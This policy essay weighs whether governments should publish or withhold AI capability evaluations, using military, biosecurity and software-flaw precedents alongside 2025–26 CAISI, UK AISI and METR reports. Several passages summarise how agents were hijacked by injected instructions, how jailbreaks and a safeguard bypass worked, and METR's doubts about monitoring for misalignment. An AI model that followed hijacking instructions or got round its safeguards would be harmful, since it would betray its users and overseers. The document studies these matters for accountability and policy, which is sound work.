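The military restricted these figures several times. NPR's *US military withholds key measures afghan war* (2017) reports that in early 2015 the NATO-led mission, Resolute Support, classified its answers to 31 of SIGAR's questions, then declassified most of them a few days after SIGAR's report came out. In the fall of 2017 the military restricted casualty and attrition figures and most assessments of what the Afghan forces could do. American commanders said the Afghan government had asked for secrecy. In January 2018, SIGAR reported that the Pentagon had also classified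 the exact strength of most Afghan forces.

That month SIGAR also had to leave out the district figures, although they were unclassified. It was given no justification, according to Stars and Stripes' *Watchdog*. A Pentagon spokesman later said that Resolute Support had "made a classification determination" (Shephard Media's *Pentagon hushes up data on Taliban in Afghan war*), but Resolute Support said that the data wasn't classified and blamed "human error" in handling NATO and US unclassified systems (Long War Journal's *Resolute Support claims human error led to withholding district control data*, 2018). On February 15 it told SIGAR that the instruction to withhold the data had been a mistake, and it also declassified a detailed control map, according to an addendum by SIGAR (2018).

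The security case for hiding the district figures was weak. Taliban commanders knew which districts they held, and the Pentagon had published population-control figures in a December 2017 report. The American commander, General John Nicholson, had discussed such figures with reporters the month before. The case for hiding casualty and attrition figures is harder to judge. Insurgents see the losses in the battles they fight, but they may not know how many soldiers are deserting across the country, and they could use that number to encourage more to leave.

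The released data reflected badly on the people who had withheld it. The share of districts under insurgent control or influence had risen from 13.3 percent in the October report to 14.3 percent, or from about 54 districts to 58. That was the highest share since SIGAR began tracking it in 2015, according to *DOD reverses policy limiting SIGAR data; new report shows record Taliban gains* (Doubleday, 2018). By May the strength figures were public again, and they showed 296,409 Afghan soldiers and police in January 2018, about 36,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to a SIGAR summary in Small Wars Journal (2018). The bad numbers don't prove that anyone meant to hide them, and a mix-up over markings is believable. The same data can embarrass the people who hold it and also help an enemy, but in this case only the embarrassment is easy to see.

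SIGAR put the restricted data in an annex closed to the public. In a tweet that VOA quoted, it pointed out that many congressional staff have no access to classified information. A classified annex can therefore satisfy a duty to inform Congress without reaching most of the people who would analyze the figures. Resolute Support later stopped assessing district control, so there were no new district figures from 2019 on.

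### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 bird flu virus can kill people but rarely spreads between them. In 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked its advisers on the misuse of biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whether the journals should publish the papers.

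The board recognized that the general result mattered because scientists had not previously known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. But the details might let someone else make the virus, so the board recommended, for the first time, publishing the conclusions without the data needed to repeat the experiments. This was close to the compromise that many people now favor for AI findings, in which a developer announces the dangerous ability but withholds the procedure.

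The journals would consider the compromise only if flu researchers and health officials could still get the full details. It failed because the government, despite trying, had not found a secure way to share them by March 2012, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The World Health Organization had meanwhile advised full publication (Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*).

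The board met again that month to consider revised papers. One author had clarified that his modified virus spread through the air but killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The board also heard a classified briefing on the security risks. It then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some revision.

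NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, and that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also thought that countries where the virus was circulating would resent the United States for redacting information they could use. The six dissenters found the Fouchier manuscript "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

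The experts on the panel had the full text and a secret briefing. Two-thirds of them thought the document was safe enough to publish, and a third thought it could help cause a pandemic. The board later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". An official who decides alone whether an AI finding is too dangerous to release makes the same sort of judgment, but nobody else is there to record a dissent.

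The health secretary accepted the recommendations in April. BioCentury's *H5N1 transmissibility paper published* (2012) reported that *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody has publicly traced an outbreak or an attack to either paper.

The episode led to a new federal policy that required agencies to look for this kind of danger during funded research, instead of waiting until a paper was ready to print. It also led to the board's November 2012 draft, which described four features that could justify restricting a result: the research creates a strain that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or weak, and misusing the information would take little extra knowledge or equipment. The board left open whether a result needed all four, but thought that one could be decisive if the danger was great enough.

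The last feature is the most useful for AI. Working attack code for an unpatched flaw has it, but a bare test score doesn't.

### Software flaws the government keeps

US agencies sometimes find software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. They can report a flaw so that the maker fixes it, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. They decide which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Unusually for a dispute over publication, officials who favor keeping a flaw fear that adversaries will install the fix too, and that the United States will lose a way into their systems.

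The review board has members from both sides of the argument, including the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps. An agency that finds a flaw submits a description and a recommendation. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they can't agree, the board votes. An agency told to disclose a flaw must do so within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are using the flaw.

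Under its current charter, dated November 2017, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether the maker can fix it and users will install the fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations, and whether the agencies could get the same results another way. It also considers how companies and allied governments would react if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw. The charter gives no formula for combining these factors, but the board is supposed to favor disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to judge the risk of their own flaws, since they don't know every machine their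 code ends up in.

Some flaws never reach the board, because an agency that buys one under a nondisclosure agreement, or gets one from a foreign government on similar terms, only has to tell the chair.

Congress gets more information than the public. The statute reproduced at congress.wiki requires the director of national intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified report each year. The report has to include how many flaws went to the board, how many the agencies disclosed, and how many bypassed review, by category. A public appendix only has to give the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have been fixed.

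The only appendix released by early 2025, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is less than a page long. The agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Ten of them were reconsidered from earlier years, so the board had kept those secret at least once before. The number fixed is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect it.

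The appendix's count of 39 disclosed flaws isn't enough to judge the process, because it omits how many the board reviewed. The government used to say that it disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviewed. If the rate was 90 percent in 2023, the board reviewed about 43 flaws and kept 4 secret. If it was 50 percent, the board reviewed 78 and kept 39 secret. An AI testing center that announced how many models it had cleared, but not how many it had tested, would likewise leave the public unable to tell what share it had cleared.

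Of the four cases, this one includes the clearest documented harm, and that harm came from secrecy. The NSA had kept flaws in Microsoft software secret, but they leaked online and criminals used them in WannaCry, a 2017 attack that hit computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, according to The Washington Times (2017). Earlier disclosure would have given victims more time, but it would not have saved everyone, because many had not installed a fix that Microsoft released about two months before the attack.

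AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because a secret flaw is valuable only until others find it. Suppose a rival has a 1 percent chance each month of finding a flaw that the NSA is keeping. Over the year until the board's next review, the chance is about 11 percent. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10 percent, the yearly chance becomes about 72 percent, and an annual review is too slow. Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change because AI will find so many flaws. Reporting more flaws also requires somewhere to send them. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government had oversold its new clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, but that it could help organizations decide what to fix first.

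### Why silence about harm proves little

In the weapons, Afghan and bird flu disputes, officials or advisers predicted that publication would help an enemy, and no public record shows that it did. This may support disclosure, but how strongly depends on whether the public would have heard about any harm.

Suppose a published report had a 20 percent chance of leading to some harm. If the public would learn of such harm only one time in ten, hearing nothing lowers the probability that it occurred to about 18 percent. If the public would learn of it eight times in ten, the probability falls to about 5 percent.

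The weapons reports are close to the 18 percent case. If a foreign military found a way to jam an American missile after reading about a fault in it, the Pentagon would have strong reason to keep that secret, and might not know where the idea came from. An outbreak of engineered flu would be much harder to hide, although proving that someone had used Fouchier's paper would be difficult. The lack of reported misuse since 2012 is therefore better evidence that the bird flu paper did no harm than the lack since 1983 is for the weapons reports.

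Harm from secrecy is also hard to trace. A company hacked through a flaw the NSA had kept secret would probably never find out that the agency knew about it. The public learned about WannaCry's origins only because somebody leaked the NSA's tools. A count of known cases would therefore be skewed by which side's failures are easier to see, and one spectacular leak shouldn't settle the question either.

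People with access to secret evidence can better judge whether publication does harm. The bird flu board heard the classified briefing, and most of its members still voted to publish. The Pentagon could likewise show the armed services committees, in a closed session, any case in which an adversary had used a test report. It would have a strong incentive to show them such a case if it had one and the committees were pressing it to restore the reports. The officials who reversed earlier restrictions on weapons reports and Afghan data presumably had access to secret reporting as well. But they were also under pressure from Congress and the press, so their reversals are only mild evidence that they knew of no serious damage.

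### Where AI assessments differ

| Case | Who owns the system | How long the finding stays current | Can outsiders repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests | The US military | Often years, until someone fixes the fault | No |
| Afghan forces | The Afghan government, with US money | A few months | Partly, since local people can see who runs a district |
| Bird flu papers | The laboratories that made the strains | Indefinitely, though better vaccines would reduce the danger | Yes, in a specialized laboratory with the methods |
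| Software flaws | The maker and its users | Until users install a fix, sometimes years | Yes, once they know where to look |
| AI assessments | Usually a private developer | Often months | Not before release, largely yes afterward |

Ownership determines who can repair a problem quietly. The Pentagon owns its missiles, so it can fix a fault without telling anyone except the contractor, which makes the weapons reports the best precedent for secrecy. When an AI model turns out to be good at hacking, the developer owns the model, but the networks at risk belong to hospitals, banks and utilities that have never seen the test. In that respect the finding is more like a software flaw than a missile fault.

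Sometimes the government owns the systems at risk. Testing of Anthropic's Mythos uncovered flaws in secret US government systems, according to *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Agencies can repair those flaws themselves, and publishing a list of them before the repairs would help only attackers. The general news that a model can find such flaws is different because it also matters to owners of private networks, which have the same kinds of weakness.

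AI findings also become outdated faster than most of the others. A 2017 RAND study that Zero Day cites found that one set of secret software flaws generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported or accidentally removed them. A fault in a fighter jet can last that long too. But a finding that only one company's model can carry out a certain attack may stop being true within months, as rivals and open-weight models catch up. Legislators who learn of it from an annual report, like the one the weapons testers write, could be reading about an ability that anyone can now download. This weakens the case for long secrecy, but it also means that a brief delay uses up much of the time when a warning is useful.

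The arguments for publishing a test result and for withholding it are both stronger when outsiders cannot repeat the test. No outsider can run the Pentagon's trials of an F-35, so an adversary learns something new from a published result, and the public has no substitute for a withheld one. The same is true of an unreleased AI model. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can test it themselves, and an official result mainly adds authority to what they can find.

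Outside researchers also need the methods to repeat a test. The redactions that the bird flu board first proposed would have made the experiments harder to misuse, but also harder for other laboratories to check. An AI report that omits its exact prompts and tools has the same drawback. Testers could address this by letting a few outside evaluators rerun the assessment in confidence, but they would have to arrange that access before they had a finding. In the bird flu case, the government started looking for a way to share the details only after the board had reviewed the papers in late 2011, and four months later it still had not found one.

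## The case for telling the public

A confidential briefing reaches only the people an official thinks to brief. The case for also publishing findings rests on four claims: people who defend private networks need a warning, citizens need to see the evidence to judge AI policy, outside experts catch mistakes in tests, and officials who can keep findings secret will tend to release the convenient ones. Governments have published enough evaluations to check these claims against experience, at least roughly.

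### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, the US testing center compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

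The center also tested how easily outsiders could misuse the models. In one set of tests, evaluators gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to pull them away from their users' tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent.

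On May 1, 2026, CAISI (2026) published a second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It covered nine benchmarks in five fields, including two whose questions the public had not seen. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
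| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |

DeepSeek had not reported results on the first three tests, and its V4 Pro model did much worse on them than the American models. According to the company's figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

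The center combined the scores using a method borrowed from school testing. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from the full set of results. On the center's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task were roughly 13 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

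The center committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also published a result that favored DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### UK AISI on Mythos

Britain has published similar detail about American models. Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* named the model and reported its results alongside those of earlier models going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag problems, which require a model to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve any of the expert-level problems before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them.

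It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The testers allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. It did not finish Cooling Tower, the institute's simulated industrial control system.

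In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. That version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

### Tests performed, tests published and who used them

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a few. From May onward, every named model on NIST's list of the center's published evaluations was Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI also publishes selectively. Unpublished evaluations can still help the developers and agencies that receive them, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

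Testers, journalists and politicians have all used the published evaluations. UK AISI and CAISI reused earlier ones when they jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, running it on The Last Ones and comparing it with GLM-5.2. Journalists used the British results to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 American report made it clear that "American AI dominates", and Senator Ted Budd cited both American reports on DeepSeek in a letter to the White House.

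There is much less public evidence that the reports changed what companies did. A business should want to know about CAISI's findings on hijacking and jailbreaks before building on a DeepSeek model, but nobody seems to have measured whether businesses chose differently after reading them.

### Warning defenders outside government

The first argument for publication has three premises: models can now damage networks that the government doesn't run, the people who run those networks don't know this, and they would act differently if they did. UK AISI's results support the first premise for small, poorly defended networks. The second is probably true of many hospitals and local utilities, which don't follow AI research. Executive Order 14409 won't do much to inform them. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that even many security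 professionals at critical infrastructure companies will not learn the results of the classified tests.

The third premise is the weakest. UK AISI ended its Mythos report by telling organizations to install updates, control who has access, configure their systems securely and keep logs. A hospital can follow that advice without knowing that a model scored 73 percent, and the Five Eyes agencies published no score when they urged organizations to prepare. The score adds little if defenders would do the same things without it.

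Details can help defenders decide what to do first. The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside the network, so Mythos's success there is a reason to divide up and monitor internal networks as well as trying to keep intruders out. The Cooling Tower results would have been useful to a water or power company. In April the institute explained that Mythos Preview had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that simulation, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later a newer version completed the simulation. A utility that followed both reports would have learned how little time it had, which it could not have learned from a general warning.

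It is not known whether any utility reacted. A government could find out fairly cheaply by sending a general warning to some organizations and a specific one to others, then comparing how quickly each group patched.

### Judging decisions without the evidence

Citizens are supposed to be able to judge what their government does and vote accordingly. When a decision about AI depends on a test result, they need to know at least some of that result to judge the decision. Hickok compares the classified tests with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In each of these areas, the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine, but the order's secret threshold has nothing similar.

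The June 12 order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 shows why the public should be told about capability assessments. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Lutnick told the company to stop exporting the models and to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier and said it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone.

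The public learned mainly from Anthropic that the reason was a suspected loophole in Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that officials had shown it a bypass that turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. The department hadn't published evidence that would let outsiders decide who was right, and the classified testing process didn't exist yet. The Brennan Center called the government's concerns "vaguely specified". It added that the decision had raised questions about whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon played a part. Allies of the administration denied that it did.

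On June 9, METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had published a summary of its tests of one of the models, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR judged it roughly in line with the existing trend. But the tests were mainly about whether the model could automate research, so they could not show how serious a loophole in Fable 5's safeguards was.

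The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. That didn't settle the argument, because Anthropic might have fixed a serious problem by then, or officials might have realized that the problem was minor.

The department could have published evidence without revealing the bypass. Suppose testers had looked for flaws in the same 20 programs with Fable 5, using the bypass, and with three other public models. If Fable 5 had found 12 flaws and the best of the others 11, Anthropic's defense would look strong, but if the best of the others had found only 2, the department's case would look strong. Publishing these counts would not show an attacker how to get around the safeguard. Officials who thought the danger was urgent could have acted first and published the comparison a week later.

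Voters rely on reporters, researchers and opposition candidates to read the benchmark tables that most citizens never will, and these readers usually have no clearance to see secret assessments. Voters also elect representatives to look at secrets for them, which partly weakens the case for telling the public, but representatives briefed in secret may be able to tell voters only that they are satisfied or worried.

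### Finding mistakes

Tests of AI models are new and easy to get wrong. If outsiders can see how testers reached a result, some will notice errors that the testers can then correct. Readers can already find weak points in the published evaluations. For example, CAISI gave models a budget of 1 million weighted tokens on its hacking benchmark. Given UK AISI's findings on larger budgets, the scores may understate what all the models can do. CAISI also disclosed that it had estimated V4 Pro's 32 percent score from a subset of the tasks.

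The British results need some caution too, because the rise from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better about 18 times in 100. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. A newspaper reader told only that the model had "doubled its success rate" could not have worked this out.

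In one case, an outside review also led to changes. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating AI research. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. It later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences.

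In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but most of her reasoning also applies to dangerous abilities. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because competitors find it hard to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry have different incentives from employees, who stand to gain if their company moves faster. If evaluators publish only their conclusions, readers can't tell whether an evaluator was careful or simply favored the company.

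The main difficulty with this argument is that reviewers don't have to be members of the public. Experts with clearances could check a secret test and see the prompts and code that a public report would leave out. Cotra herself accepts that perfect transparency isn't possible. In an investigation she worked on, METR described its methods but did not share its prompts. Secret review can therefore catch many technical mistakes, perhaps more than publication would. It is less likely to catch the reviewers' own mistakes, because the agency that chose them may be the only one that can see their work.

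### Releasing only what suits

Officials have reasons to prefer some findings to others. They may want to show that their country is ahead, protect a company they work with or avoid questions about why they didn't act. If they also decide what to publish, the public will see a slanted selection even when every published report is accurate.

The best illustration is the joint report on Kimi K3, which UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model. They asked Kimi K3 to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5.

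This information concerns a dangerous ability of American models, and the testers turned off those models' safeguards to measure it. The written findings did not name the models, but the numbers came out while CAISI was reportedly under instructions to stop publishing its reports. If a score of 20 out of 41 is safe to publish when it shows a Chinese model is behind, officials should explain why a similar score would be dangerous in a report about an American model.

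Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI also tests American models, often before release and under agreements that don't provide for publication. This selection doesn't require anyone to hide an embarrassing result, but it has the same effect on readers, who get regular reports on how Chinese models fail and very few on how American ones do.

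Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let CAISI publish, arguing that open findings help later researchers and strengthen the whole American AI industry. He described CAISI's staff as a trusted resource for the country's leading developers and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He sent copies to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, the White House chief of staff and the NSA's director. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) made the letter public on June 30.

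Budd's reasons were mostly about competition with China, and he did not mention voters' need to judge policy. On July 17, three weeks after he wrote, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. The assessment was consistent with the DeepSeek reports he had cited, but it only partly met his request, which covered CAISI's research in general.

Requiring agencies to publish everything could discourage thorough testing. METR has acknowledged that disclosure can give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's summary of one of its preliminary papers. An official who knows that every bad result will reach the newspapers might order fewer tests or easier ones. A duty to publish therefore works better with a separate duty to test. Agencies could also publish a list of the tests they had completed, without the results, so that outsiders would at least know what was missing.

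### False alarms, hype and rivals

People who worry about false alarms have a point, because results from a simulated network may not hold on a real one. A headline about an AI taking over a company's computers could lead a hospital to spend money it needs elsewhere. UK AISI tried to prevent this by stating that its test had no human defenders or defensive software and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. Quinn accordingly wrote that the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

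Acting on a warning can be worthwhile even if most warnings are false alarms. Suppose an urgent round of patching costs a hospital $20,000 and a successful attack would cost it $2 million. Patching after every warning saves money if it prevents an attack more than once in every hundred warnings. The larger danger is that staff start ignoring warnings after repeated false alarms. Agencies can reduce this danger by saying how confident they are in each warning and publishing a correction when they are wrong.

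The risk of hype is a reason for governments to publish more of their test results. A developer can gain from claiming that its model is too dangerous to release, because the claim also advertises how powerful the model is. When the government keeps its tests secret, the developer's account is often the only one the public hears. Independent results can differ from that account, as when CAISI's work on V4 Pro put the model about six months further behind than DeepSeek's own figures did. Governments exaggerate too. Lutnick's claim of dominance went further than benchmark scores could support, but anyone could compare it with the scores because CAISI had published them.

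The worry about rivals is harder to answer. A published ranking gives every company and country a target, and some will speed up in response. A finding that AI greatly speeds up a company's own research might encourage competitors to automate theirs. Publishing that a company is ahead probably helps its rivals less than publishing how it got there. Anthropic appears to have made that distinction in November, when it let METR publish its overall conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but removed most of the supporting evidence.

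### Letting an outsider read the private version

METR's work for Anthropic offers a compromise between publication and secrecy, in which an outside group reads confidential material and tells the public what it thinks. METR had already tried this on a larger scale in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

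In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

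Without the review, people who read only the public version would not have known that it made the monitoring look better than it was. But Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. A veto can still distort the record, because readers never see the reviews a company blocks.

The terms then improved from October 15, when Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company could still redact confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators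 found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

The same work showed that Anthropic's public statement differed from what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but most readers would have taken it to mean something well short of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated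 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Thresholds can also change between reports. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An outsider who has both the old and new wording can check whether a model would have crossed the earlier threshold, which is impossible if the threshold is secret.

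*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. These are fair criticisms of METR as a regulator, but it has done better as a source of information, repeatedly publishing conclusions less reassuring than Anthropic's own.

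### Assessors with security clearances

METR can't do the same for the government's classified tests unless its staff get clearances and an agency gives them access. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu details the proposal to give the job to federally funded research centers. Liu's main complaint about Executive Order 14409 is that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

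Candidates for the role of trusted partner include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Both already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that the extra step would take time and resources. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing the partners.

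This would help with technical mistakes without requiring anyone to publish a secret, but it would do less about convenient findings. The centers are independent of AI developers, but they get their work from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so an assessor might hesitate to embarrass an important customer. The public would also learn nothing unless the assessors could speak publicly. One remedy would be to adopt METR's rule and let them publish a short statement on whether they agreed with the NSA's decision and whether their reasons depended on classified evidence.

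### Publishing later

Delay is the simplest compromise. How long officials should wait depends on how soon an adversary would have the ability anyway, and published evaluations give some indication of this. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. By late July, Kimi K3 had finished it too, though only once in ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model within days. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

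For a finding like "a model can take over a small company's network", secrecy would have been useful for about three or four months. After that, it would mainly have kept the finding from defenders. Two examples can't establish a general rule, and the lag may be longer for the hardest tasks, but they suggest that a delay of a year or more is too long for most results about hacking.

Evaluators can also publish quickly. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published its results nine days later. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so defenders learned about the model's abilities before anyone could download it and remove its safeguards.

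Delay is risky because the official who wants to keep a finding secret usually also decides when the delay ends. The pause in CAISI's reports outlasted the transition that was meant to justify it. A fixed date would be safer. When a test ends, the agency could set a publication date, perhaps 90 days later. The score and a description of the test would come out on that date unless the agency gave a specific written reason for an extension. Attack code and weapons procedures would stay secret for longer.

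## What Congress is told, and what proposed laws would add

Executive Order 14409 has the NSA's director set a secret threshold for dangerous hacking ability, but it doesn't require anyone to tell Congress when a model crosses it. Older law on intelligence oversight partly fills this gap, because the NSA answers to two congressional committees for its intelligence work. How much of the gap it fills depends on whether testing an AI model counts as intelligence work. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed more specific rules. The most detailed proposal would send most findings to the Commerce Department and require prompt notice to congressional committees only if the government acted on a finding.

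### The duty to inform two committees

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities (50 U.S.C. 3091). Section 3092 puts a similar duty on the director of national intelligence and the head of every agency that does intelligence work. They must report significant failures and significant activities they expect to begin, and must hand over material about intelligence activities when either committee asks for it.

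Suppose the NSA finds that an unreleased model can take control of water pumps. If the agency treats the test as an intelligence activity and the result as significant, it sends both intelligence committees a classified notice. Cleared staff read the notice in a secure room and advise each chair and senior minority member on what to ask. Either committee may then hold a closed briefing, request the full test report, or ask what the agency has told the utilities. Nobody publishes anything, and legislators outside the committees may never learn of the notice.

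The duty has weak points. Officials have to comply only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. The law doesn't define a significant activity, and the closest it comes to setting a deadline is the word "currently". But officials can't cite the act as authority for withholding information from the committees just because it is classified. A committee that feels misled can issue a subpoena, delay a nominee or cut a program's funding, but only if it learns that information was withheld.

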